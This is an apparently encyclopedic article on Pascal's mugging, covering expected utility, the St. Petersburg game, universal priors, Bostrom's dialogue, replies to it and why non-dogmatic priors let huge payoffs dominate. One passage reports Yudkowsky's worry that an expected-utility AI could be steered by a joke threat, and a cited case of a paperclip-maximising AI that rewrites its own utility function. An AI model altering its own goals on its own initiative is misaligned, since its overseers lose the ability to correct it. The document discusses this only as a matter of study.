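# Pascal's mugging and the weight that non-dogmatic probabilities give to enormous payoffs

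## Expected utility, the St. Petersburg game and universal priors

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally under uncertainty. A stranger with no credentials asks for a small sum of money and promises an enormous reward in return. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny probability that the stranger is honest seems to make paying rational. This conclusion looks absurd, and philosophers disagree about which premise to reject.

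The problem arises even without the mugger. Anyone who never completely rules out strange possibilities, and who sets no upper limit on value, already gives some probability to worlds with enormous payoffs. Those payoffs can outweigh everything else in the expected utility calculation, or leave it with no definite answer.

### Expected utility

The standard rule ranks acts by their expected utility. The agent lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility (a number for how good the outcome is), and adds up the products:

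$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. The rational act is the one with the highest total. Decision theorists usually read the probabilities as degrees of belief, so the formula also applies to one-off events.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 utils (units of utility) in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 utils if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

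If the ranking of outcomes stays the same but the utilities change to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and unencumbered, then leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So a utility function has to represent the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Its zero point and unit can be chosen freely, as they can for Celsius and Fahrenheit. One convenient choice is to set the present situation at zero and let one util be the value of one happy day.

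Suppose an agent holds that every happy day is as good as every other, however many she has already had. Then a million happy days are worth a million utils, and for any outcome she can think of there is another at least twice as good, so her utility function is unbounded. The same is true of someone who thinks saving two million people is twice as good as saving one million, because the millionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first. Either agent's utility would be bounded only if she held that, past some point, a further day or life adds next to nothing.

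Some goods do stop adding utility past a certain amount. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes an ice-cream lover who gets one util from each tablespoon up to a pint (32 tablespoons) and none from the thirty-third. This is much harder to believe of happy days or other people's lives.

### The St. Petersburg game

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss $k$, the player receives a prize worth $2^k$ utils.

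| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize in utils | Probability × prize | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 10 |
| 40 | about 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 1.1 trillion | 1 | 40 |

Each row adds exactly 1 util and the rows never stop, so the sum passes every finite number. Yet every prize on the list is finite. (The coin might in principle never land heads, but that has probability zero.)

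The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports an argument by Alan Hájek and Harris Nover that reaches the same result without using arithmetic with infinity. If the casino calls the game off after $n$ tosses without heads, the game is worth $n$ utils. The full game pays the same as this shortened game whenever the shortened game pays, and it also pays when the shortened game pays nothing. The full game is therefore better than every shortened game, however large $n$ is, so no finite price for it is too high.

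Almost nobody accepts this in practice. The player has a three-in-four chance of winning 4 or less. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even 25 dollars for the version with dollar prizes. A player who did would come out ahead only if the first four tosses were all tails, which happens one time in sixteen. The decision theorist James Joyce pointed out that the holder of a ticket with infinite expected utility should refuse to swap it for any of its possible prizes, even though she knows she will end up with one of them.

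The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey replied that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, since no bank has unlimited funds. This objection works against a casino that pays in money, but the prizes could be something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests days in Heaven, and it is hard to see why the later days should be worth less than the earlier ones.

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the first version of the St. Petersburg game to Pierre Rémond de Montmort in a letter of September 1713. A die was rolled until a six came up, and the prize was 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, depending on the number of rolls. Montmort answered that such problems "have no difficulty" but never calculated the expected payoff. Its sum diverges faster than that of the modern game, because each term is five thirds of the one before. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die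 with a coin in 1728.

Nicolaus was inclined to neglect the very unlikely prizes. Cramer instead thought that a sensible person would get no more pleasure from a larger sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. He added that the paradox also disappears if the value of money keeps rising but ever more slowly, for instance as the square root of the amount. Under the square-root rule, his game is worth about 2.9 coins.

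Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a similar solution in 1738 in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, from which the game takes its name. He proposed that the utility of money is its logarithm, so that each doubling of a sum adds the same amount of utility. With logarithms to base 10, a prize of $2^k$ dollars is worth about $0.301k$ utils. Each successive prize is therefore worth about 0.301 utils more than the last but is half as likely, and the expected utility comes to about 0.602 utils, the utility of 4 dollars.

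This works only for the original prizes. The logarithm grows slowly but without limit, so prizes that grow fast enough can still make the expected utility infinite. Suppose the game pays 10 to the power $2^k$ dollars when the first heads comes on toss $k$. The prize is 100 dollars on the first toss, 10,000 on the second, and a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros on the tenth. The base-10 logarithms of these prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time the probability halves. Each possible outcome therefore adds 1 util, and the total is infinite.

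The economist Karl Menger saw in 1934 that the trick is general. Take any unbounded utility function $U$. For each $k$ there must be some outcome $x_k$ with a utility of at least $2^k$, because otherwise $2^k$ would be a ceiling. Offer $x_k$ with probability $1/2^k$. Each row then contributes at least 1 util, so

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^k}\,U(x_k) \;\ge\; 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots = \infty.$$

The proof assumes only that $U$ has no upper limit. Diminishing returns therefore don't solve the problem if utility can still grow without limit, which is why Menger thought that only a cap on utility would solve it. It is simplest to state the prizes in utils rather than money from the start, since, as the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it, "There is no law of the diminishing utility of utiles."

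### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal's argument for belief in God, from the *Pensées* of 1670, gets its infinity in a different way. If God exists, believers gain an infinitely happy life; if not, they lose something finite. Any positive probability times an infinite reward is infinite, so belief has the higher expected utility however doubtful God's existence may be. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* adds that the probability must not be infinitesimal, that is, smaller than every positive real number.)

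Pascal's wager requires an outcome of infinite value. There are good grounds for excluding such outcomes, since ordinary expected utility theory assigns each outcome a real number, and infinity is not one. But excluding them doesn't resolve the St. Petersburg game, in which every outcome has a finite value and only the expectation is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes the two as different ways in which infinite utility can arise in a decision. Pascal's mugging is named after the wager, but the stranger's reward is finite, which makes it closer to the St. Petersburg game.

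### Priors and short descriptions

The examples so far, a fair coin and a weather forecast, came with probabilities, but a stranger's promise does not. In Bayesian reasoning, an agent starts with a prior, the probabilities she holds before taking some body of evidence into account, and updates it on the evidence to get a posterior.

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a coin having two heads, and otherwise takes it to be fair. She then sees ten heads in a row. A two-headed coin was certain to produce that run and a fair coin had one chance in 1,024, so the posterior probability of two heads is about 51 percent. But updating multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at exactly zero stays there whatever she sees, which is a strong reason to assign zero sparingly.

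There are infinitely many hypotheses, so they cannot all have the same positive probability without the total exceeding 1. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1964 solution as combining two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest. Solomonoff's prior keeps every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives simpler ones more weight.

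The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$ on some fixed general-purpose computer. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers. One is random, and in general no program for it is much shorter than the number itself. The other consists of a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print.

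The second number is nearly 10 to the power 1,000, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10 to the power 80). So a number can be huge and still simple. Changing the 1,000 in the loop to 1,000,000 adds three characters to the program and 999,000 digits to the number it prints.

The universal prior gives a hypothesis $h$ the weight

$$w(h) = 2^{-K(h)}.$$

Each extra bit of description halves the weight. A hypothesis that takes 10 bits to state gets about one part in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one part in a million. The formula corresponds to feeding the computer random bits, one coin toss for each. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$, so any given short program turns up far more often than any given long one. No computable hypothesis gets zero, and with a suitable encoding of programs the weights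 add up to no more than 1.

This prior cannot be computed. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence because it can calculate the predictor's forecasts, but the predictor never learns to foresee it. Solomonoff's method does learn every computable pattern, so it cannot be computable. It is at best an ideal that real reasoners might approximate.

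Researchers also disagree about whether the prior should be called "universal". Rathmanner and Hutter call it "completely objective". But complexity depends on the choice of computer, and for any string, someone could build a contrived machine on which its complexity is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that a natural machine has no such bias, but concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition. Sterkenburg objects that an object's complexities on two machines can differ by any amount if the machines are chosen after the object. He also points out that considering only computable hypotheses is an assumption about the world.

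These are serious complaints about the prior as a guide to belief in any particular hypothesis, but they matter less to whether an expected utility is infinite. For any two fixed machines, some program translates from one to the other, and its length limits how far their complexities can differ, with the same limit for every object. The weights therefore differ by at most a constant factor, and a change of that size cannot make a divergent sum of positive terms converge.

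### Up-arrow notation

A short description can specify a number much larger than the thousand 9s. The computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced the standard notation for such numbers in 1976. It uses arrows, which are written as carets in plain text.

A single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, or repeated multiplication, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A double arrow is repeated exponentiation, which builds a tower of powers as tall as the number on the right. Evaluation starts at the top of the tower, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, about 7.6 trillion.

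A triple arrow repeats the double arrow, so 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3). This is a tower of 3s with 3^^3, or about 7.6 trillion, levels. A tower of only four levels, 3^^4, is 3 to the power of about 7.6 trillion, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. The fifth level raises 3 to the power of that number, and more than seven trillion levels remain. Yet "3^^^3" is five characters long, and a program of a few lines would compute the number, given enough time and memory.

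## How the mugger's offer works

The first published version of the mugging is *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. (In the film *The Matrix*, the Matrix is a computer simulation that its inhabitants take for the real world.) The quadruple arrow repeats the triple arrow, so 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3).

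Yudkowsky granted that the threat is less simple than it sounds. Our world would have to be a computation inside a larger one that can run simulations of any finite size, and the stranger would have to be in contact with someone outside our world. A program that specified this would be long, so the universal prior gives the hypothesis a very low weight, but nowhere near low enough to offset a number as large as 3^^^^3. Even if the weight were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give, near enough, 3^^^^3.

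He worried about what a machine would do with this calculation. Most people laugh off the threat and plan for the likely case, that the stranger is a philosopher who wants quick cash. An AI that actually calculated complexities and probabilities would not dismiss the threat unless its code made it. If someone tried the threat on it as a joke, tiny differences between tiny probabilities could override everything else in its calculations, including the fate of the Earth. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a later example, in which an AI that wants only paperclips receives a threat to eradicate them on a cosmic scale. A credence of one in a trillion would be enough to make it give in, so it might choose to rewrite its own utility function to become immune to such threats.

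### Bostrom's dialogue

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. In his three-page dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet in a dark alley. Pascal declines. The mugger then offers to pay him double the wallet's value tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the value.

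The mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he will keep his promise. Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value of the wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, which makes the new offer 20,000. At odds of 1 in 1,000, that would be worth 20 livres, twice what Pascal would give up. But Pascal answers that his 1 in 1,000 was for a promise of 100 livres. He thinks 20,000 is much less likely, and doubts that the mugger has that much money.

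So the mugger offers utility instead of money. He has heard that Pascal maximizes expected utility and measures it in happy days of life. Pascal confirms this and says that his utility function is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he believes in neither risk aversion nor temporal discounting (valuing a good less because it comes later). The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers that let him give Pascal any finite amount of utility.

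Pascal puts his credence in the powers at 1 in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to deliver on "any promise" he might make that night, however extravagant. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion, reasoning that if the man really were an Operator, it would not be far-fetched to suppose that he was also honest.

The rest is arithmetic. They agree that the 10 livres are worth one happy day, or 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be a fair bet, with an expected gain of 1 util against a cost of 1 util. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

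$$10^{18} \times 10^{-16} - 1 = 100 - 1 = 99 \text{ utils.}$$

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, and after some hesitation he hands over the wallet.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the mugger's reasoning needs these premises:

1. Pascal's utility is the number of happy days he gets. Every day counts the same, whenever it comes, and there is no upper limit.
2. He is not averse to risk, so a probability $p$ of gaining $u$ utils is worth $pu$ utils to him.
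3. The wallet is worth 1 util.
4. His credence that the mugger has the powers and will keep any promise is 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is tiny but not zero.
5. This credence does not drop when the mugger names the reward.
6. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility.
7. Therefore, once the mugger has promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days, Pascal ought to pay.

The offer of a longer life depends heavily on Pascal not discounting future happiness. A thousand quadrillion days is about 2.7 quadrillion years, some 200,000 times the present age of the universe. If Pascal valued each year of happiness 1 percent less than the year before, all those years would be worth only about 100 happy years now, and his odds of getting them are so low that the offer would be worth almost nothing. The mugger could avoid this problem by offering more intense happiness instead of a longer life,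 since he claims he can deliver any finite amount of utility. He says that knowing Pascal's views on risk and time makes things easier but isn't strictly necessary.

The particular credence doesn't matter much either. If Pascal had said 1 in $10^{30}$, the mugger would have promised $10^{32}$ days, and the expected surplus would again have been 99 utils. Pascal therefore can't easily escape the problem by being more skeptical, as long as he settles on a single credence in advance.

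### One credence for any promise

Nobody in the dialogue states premise 5, but the argument depends mostly on it. When the mugger offers livres, Pascal sensibly lowers his credence as the promised sum rises. A credence just below 1 in 2,000 is enough to make 20,000 livres a bad bet. The mugger then asks about "any promise", which gets Pascal to state a credence before he hears the reward, and Pascal never revises it.

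Let $p(N)$ be Pascal's credence, once he has heard the offer, that he will receive the $N$ utils promised. Paying costs him 1 util, so the offer is worth taking only if

$$N \times p(N) > 1.$$

Whether a larger promise would persuade Pascal depends on how $p(N)$ changes as $N$ grows. The table compares four possibilities. In each, Pascal's credence is 1 in 10 quadrillion when the promise is 10 quadrillion utils, so he is indifferent to that offer.

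| How credence changes with the reward $N$ | Expected reward at $N = 10^{16}$ | At $N = 10^{18}$ | At $N = 10^{30}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 1 util | 100 utils | $10^{14}$ utils |
| Falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 1 util | 10 utils | $10^{7}$ utils |
| Falls as $1/N$ | 1 util | 1 util | 1 util |
| Falls as $1/N^2$ | 1 util | 0.01 utils | $10^{-14}$ utils |

The mugger can win even if Pascal's credence falls as the promised reward $N$ grows. If credence falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, he only has to name a large enough reward, and a larger one if Pascal starts out more skeptical. If credence falls as $1/N$, raising the reward doesn't improve the offer. So the mugger can be sure of finding a winning offer, however skeptical Pascal is to begin with, only if credence falls more slowly than $1/N$.

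Asking for the credence first is therefore convenient but not essential to the problem. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* omits the question. In his version, a shifty man asks for some pocket change and promises in return to cast a spell that saves a quadrillion people in another dimension. Expected utility favors paying whenever the credence in that promise is high enough, given that a quadrillion lives are at stake.

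*Counting On Numbers*, Peter Baumann's (2009) reply to Bostrom in the same issue of the journal *Analysis*, opens with a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play it if they had to go first. In a second game, the player who goes second wins if his number $m$ multiplied by $1/n$ is more than 1, where $n$ is the first player's number. The two games are equivalent, since the second player wins whenever $m$ is larger than $n$. Pascal is in the first player's position when he says "1 in 10 quadrillion" before the mugger names the reward.

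The comparison explains why the trick works, but it doesn't show that Pascal made a mistake. If his credence in a promise has a lower limit, he loses whether he or the mugger goes first. The online essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* agrees with Baumann about the order of play but objects that he gives no argument for it, beyond calling a probability that doesn't depend on the reward "extremely implausible".

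Baumann's view fits money well, because a man who can find 100 livres may not be able to find 20,000. Magic has no such limit, which supports treating the probability as independent of the amount promised. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the mugger would use the same mechanism to supply any amount, so Pascal's belief should depend on whether the mechanism exists. If someone can break the laws of nature to provide a billion years of happiness, it is not obvious why two billion should be half as likely.

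One commenter on that post replied with an example. Suppose Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver on any promise at 1 in $10^{30}$, and the mugger then promises to do an easy card trick. Pascal should expect him to manage it, with a probability of perhaps 0.8. So Pascal can't apply his credence about promises in general to a particular promise, and he should lower it when he hears an astronomical number, just as he raises it when he hears "card trick". Another commenter replied that the mugger can do a card trick without magic. That seems right, and it limits what the example proves. The mugger can keep ordinary promises by ordinary means, but he would need magic to provide 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and the card trick gives no reason to think the magic less likely as the number rises.

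A better reason is that liars benefit from big numbers. A real Operator might promise any amount at all, while a swindler facing an expected utility maximizer will name whatever number makes the sum come out in his favor. Bayes' theorem turns this into a correction:

$$\frac{P(\text{honest} \mid N)}{P(\text{liar} \mid N)} = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{liar})} \times \frac{P(N \mid \text{honest})}{P(N \mid \text{liar})}$$

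Here $N$ stands for the event that the mugger names the number $N$. Suppose liars are a thousand times as likely as honest Operators to name 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's credence then drops from $10^{-16}$ to about $10^{-19}$, and the offer is worth a tenth of a util, so he keeps his wallet. But the mugger could have named a number ten thousand times larger. To protect Pascal against every offer, the last fraction has to shrink at least as fast as $1/N$, however large $N$ gets.

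It is hard to see why it should. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about this. One thought that anyone able to carry out such a threat would do better to exaggerate it and ask for more money, and that past a certain size the number means nothing to the victim. Another answered that a liar who has already reached 3^^^3 has no reason to go higher. If so, liars don't become steadily more likely than honest Operators to name a number as it gets larger, so the correction stops growing while the reward continues to grow.

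Bostrom's mugger insists that his word must count at least a little in his favor. The philosophers Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan disagree in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023). They argue that someone with transdimensional powers would hardly need Pascal's 10 livres, so a man who claims such powers and asks for money has given evidence that he lacks them. This is plausible, but it applies equally to a promise of a thousand days and a promise of a quadrillion. The request lowers Pascal's credence by a fixed factor, and a larger reward can make up for it.

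### Pascal asks to hear the reward first

Most of Hiller and Hasan's article is an alternative ending to Bostrom's dialogue, in which Pascal has learned to be careful. He won't give odds for "any promise". Whatever figure he names, he says, the mugger may come up with a reward so extravagant that its probability is lower still. The mugger replies that he can always give a probability now and revise it when he hears more. Pascal still refuses to commit himself to a lower limit, and the mugger settles for a formula that gives a credence for every possible reward. Pascal's credence that he would receive $x$ promised days of bliss is

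$$p(x) = \frac{1}{10^6 \times (x + 1{,}000)}.$$

For a single day this is about one in a billion. For large $x$ it falls as $1/x$, so no promise is worth as much as a millionth of a day. If the mugger could only name a number, Pascal would have no reason to accept the offer.

The mugger has another move. He introduces his Boss, who has arranged that whenever he would promise $x$ days, $2^x$ colleagues silently promise the same. The total on offer is now more than $x \times 2^x$ days, while the formula still falls only as $1/x$. Pascal has guessed that the mugger will promise $x$ days with probability $1/2^x$, which exactly offsets the number of colleagues. Each possible $x$ therefore contributes

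$$\frac{1}{2^x} \times 2^x \times x \times p(x) = \frac{x}{10^6 \times (x + 1{,}000)}$$

to the expected reward. These terms approach one millionth of a day and never run out, so they add up to infinity. Pascal objects that the story about the colleagues is crazy and gives it odds of 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing an infinite sum by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it infinite.

Pascal can still escape by replacing $x$ with $2^x$ in the denominator of his formula. The mugger then asks what reason he has for the new formula, apart from wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal has none. The objection is fair, because a credence should reflect how likely something is, and Pascal is working backward from the decision he wants.

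*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also argues against credences that fall faster than the reward grows. Suppose that instead of asking for 20 dollars once, the mugger asks for a penny 2,000 times, promising a small reward each time. An agent with such credences might accept every small deal and reject the large one, although the totals are the same. This is less of a problem than the essay suggests, because small promises from strangers are easier to believe than large ones, and an agent who loses a few pennies to broken promises will learn to stop paying. The essay also calls it strange that a credence falling exactly as $1/N$ makes every promise equally valuable, whatever its size, and it is, but giving up the wallet is much stranger.

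Yudkowsky argued that no reasonable prior could fall this quickly, because a short program can describe an enormous number, so the stakes grow much faster than the complexity of the hypothesis.

### Threats and promises

Yudkowsky's stranger makes a threat and Bostrom's mugger offers a trade, but the two cases are the same for an agent who only compares expected utilities. In both, she multiplies the stakes by how much paying changes their probability, and compares the result with the price. Several commenters asked why refusing to pay should make the 3^^^^3 deaths any more likely. The usual answer was that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict, and that with stakes this large, even a small difference is enough to justify paying, unless opposite possibilities cancel it out.

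*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests that an agent can deal with a mugger's threat by committing to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. This policy does not help against Bostrom's mugger, because he offers a trade of that kind.

The two versions also assume different things about the utility function, since the threat requires harms that can grow without limit and the promise requires goods that can. Someone might well believe that extra happy days eventually stop mattering to her and still think that every further death is as bad as the last. Bostrom's mugger seems to anticipate this when, toward the end, he brings up the orphans of the Seventh Dimension, who will be better off if Pascal pays, and of whom there are "so very, very, very many".

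### Why finite stakes matter

Shortly before he gives in, Pascal admits he has doubts about the mathematics of infinity and wonders whether infinite values exist. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". His offer therefore avoids the best-known objections to Pascal's wager.

One problem with an infinite reward is that it makes too many acts equally good. If belief in God has infinite expected utility, so does tossing a coin and believing only if it lands heads, because half of infinity is still infinity. The mugger's offer avoids this problem because its reward is finite. Paying has an expected surplus of 99 utils and tossing a coin to decide whether to pay has an expected surplus of 49.5, so expected utility theory ranks paying first.

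The other familiar objection is that there are many possible gods, including some who would reward only atheists. As Yudkowsky observed, it is easy to argue that infinite expectations on the two sides cancel, since infinities are "featureless and blank" and all seem to be the same size. But finite quantities cancel only if they are exactly equal. If the probability that paying saves 3^^^^3 people exceeds the probability that paying kills them by even one part in a googol (10 to the power 100), the difference is still enough to favor paying.

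However, "strictly finite" means only that each reward is finite, as in the St. Petersburg game, and there is no largest one. When Hiller and Hasan's Pascal asks exactly where the powers end, the mugger has to explain that he can deliver any finite amount.

### Whether Bostrom meant a reductio

Kaczmarek reads the dialogue as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a set of premises by deriving something absurd from them. On his reading, the dialogue targets standard expected value theory, which Bostrom takes to imply fanaticism. Fanaticism is the thesis that for any sure good and any probability, however small, some larger good at that probability is better.

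Bostrom doesn't say in the dialogue that he intends it as a reductio. It ends with the mugger's thanks, and its only footnote credits Yudkowsky with the name and thanks two colleagues. The orphans and the foreign trade with the Seventh Dimension suggest that readers should find the outcome ridiculous, but a reductio doesn't identify the faulty premise, and neither does Bostrom. The absurdity doesn't depend on the magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) replaces the magic with plausible claims about humanity's long-term future.

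Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, and that he had no satisfactory solution. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he wrote that the problem seemed to arise from combining conventional decision theory with conventional epistemology "in the obvious way". The fault may therefore lie in the theory of belief as well as the theory of choice.

### Pascal tells Arnauld

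Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a conversation between Pascal and his friend Arnauld, who warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people with unbounded utility functions. Arnauld advises him to plan for his own mistakes, since nobody can reliably tell a probability of $10^{-16}$ from one of $10^{-19}$. Suppose half the muggers Pascal might meet have a $10^{-16}$ chance of being honest, half have a $10^{-20}$ chance, and he cannot tell them apart. As far as he can know in advance, the chance that a mugger is honest is about $5 \times 10^{-17}$, whatever he guesses on the night. Suppose also that the mugger tailors his offer to look worth 1.5 utils to Pascal. If Pascal guesses $10^{-16}$, the mugger will promise $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ days, but the offer is really worth only 0.75 utils, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If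 he guesses $10^{-20}$, the mugger has to promise $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ days, which is worth about 7,500 utils. Pascal concludes, unhappily, that he should turn away the muggers who seem honest and pay the ones who seem especially crooked. Arnauld thinks that people tend to overestimate very small probabilities and so should often scale down the expected value of long shots. But the correction is always finite, and he admits that it changes only which rewards are large enough to make Pascal pay.

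## Why a non-dogmatic prior cannot keep pace with the size of payoffs

In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger can be sure of finding a winning offer only if Pascal's credence falls more slowly than 1/N as the promised reward N grows. A prior can rule nothing out without falling that slowly. Ruling nothing out is the weaker of two meanings of "non-dogmatic".

### Priors that rule nothing out

In the weak sense, a prior is non-dogmatic if it gives every possible payoff some positive probability. Philosophers call a more general version of this condition regularity. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) defines a credence function as regular if it gives positive credence to every proposition that is true in at least one possible world. The definition leaves open whether the possible worlds include all logically possible worlds or only some of them.

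In the usual betting argument for regularity, Pascal has credence zero in something that might be true. He therefore expects to lose nothing by promising to pay someone 1 livre if it is true, so he should be willing to make that promise for free. But he might lose a livre by it, and he cannot gain anything.

Regularity does not help the mugger much. Suppose the possible payoffs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Pascal gives a payoff of $n$ utils the probability $2^{-n}$. These probabilities add up to 1 and none of them is zero. The expected payoff is

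$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n \times 2^{-n} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{3}{8} + \frac{4}{16} + \cdots = 2.$$

Large promises do not persuade this Pascal, because a payoff of 100 utils contributes less than $10^{-28}$ to the sum, and larger payoffs contribute even less.

Another regular prior gives a payoff of $n$ the probability $1/(n(n+1))$, so payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. The probabilities also add up to 1, but a payoff of $n$ contributes $1/(n+1)$ to the expectation, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. So a regular prior can give either a finite or an infinite expectation.

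The first prior is far too steep for ordinary life. A patient who held it would need evidence of about $10^{301}$ to 1 to believe that a treatment could give her another 1,000 happy days. But a finite expected payoff doesn't require such a steep prior. If the probability of a payoff of $n$ falls as $1/n^3$, a payoff of 1,000 has a probability of about 1 in 1.2 billion, and the expected payoff is about 1.4 utils. Any exponent greater than 2 also keeps the expected payoff finite.

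### A floor under every hypothesis

The strong sense comes from work by the mathematician Peter de Blanc on whether expected utilities converge. The agents that de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered give a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits their observations. He also required a positive floor under these probabilities, which a program could compute from the description of each hypothesis. If $d$ describes the hypothesis $h_d$, there must be a computable function $g$ such that

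$$0 < g(d) \le P(h_d).$$

The prior need not be computable, as the universal prior shows: it is not computable but has a computable floor. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), a survey of the theory, gives the reason. Anyone can turn a string of $L$ bits into a self-contained message by writing each bit twice and adding 01 at the end. The computer reads the message in pairs and stops at the first pair whose digits differ. The Kolmogorov complexity of the string is therefore at most $2L$ plus a constant. So a hypothesis with a program of $L$ bits gets a prior of at least some constant times $2^{-2L}$, and finding this floor only requires counting the bits.

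The prior that gives payoff $n$ the probability $2^{-n}$ has no such floor. Although $2^{-n}$ is easy to calculate from $n$, the description might be a program that prints $n$ only after an immense calculation, and the floor has to come from the program's text, without waiting for the program to finish.

Suppose there were a floor. Then for any length $L$ we could calculate the floor's lowest value for programs of up to $L$ bits. Any payoff $n$ that one of these programs prints would have a probability $2^{-n}$ of at least that value, so $n$ could not exceed some limit $B(L)$ that we could also calculate. A program could then calculate $B(L)$, add 1 and print the result. It would consist of some fixed code and the number $L$, which takes roughly $\log_2 L$ bits. If $L$ is large enough, this program is shorter than $L$ bits, yet it prints a number larger than any program of up to $L$ bits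 can print. This is a contradiction, so there is no floor.

### Size against description length

The same reasoning shows that no computable function of a program's length bounds the number the program can print. The universal prior weights programs by their length, not by the time or memory they need, as Yudkowsky's original post emphasized.

Suppose that describing a simulator who runs our world and hands out payoffs takes 1,000,000 bits, about as much as 20,000 words of plain English text. The hypothesis then has a prior of

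$$2^{-1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{-301{,}030}.$$

Specifying a payoff of $10^{10^{10}}$ utils might take another 50 bits, which divides the prior by about $10^{15}$. Multiplying the payoff by its probability gives

$$10^{10{,}000{,}000{,}000} \times 10^{-301{,}030} \times 10^{-15} = 10^{9{,}999{,}698{,}955}.$$

The million bits of complexity have barely changed the exponent. To bring the product down to 1, the description would have to be about 33 billion bits long, or 4 gigabytes. Even that length would offset only this particular payoff, since the simulator could add another level to the tower of exponents with a few more bits.

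In general, the complexity penalty offsets a payoff of $N$ utils only if the whole hypothesis takes about $\log_2 N$ bits to describe.

| Payoff in utils | Characters needed to write it | Bits of description needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 5 | about 60 |
| 10^100 | 6 | about 332 |
| 10^10^10 | 8 | about 33 billion |
| 10^10^100 | 9 | about 3.3 × 10^100 |
| 3^^^3 | 5 | more than a tower of 3s one level shorter |

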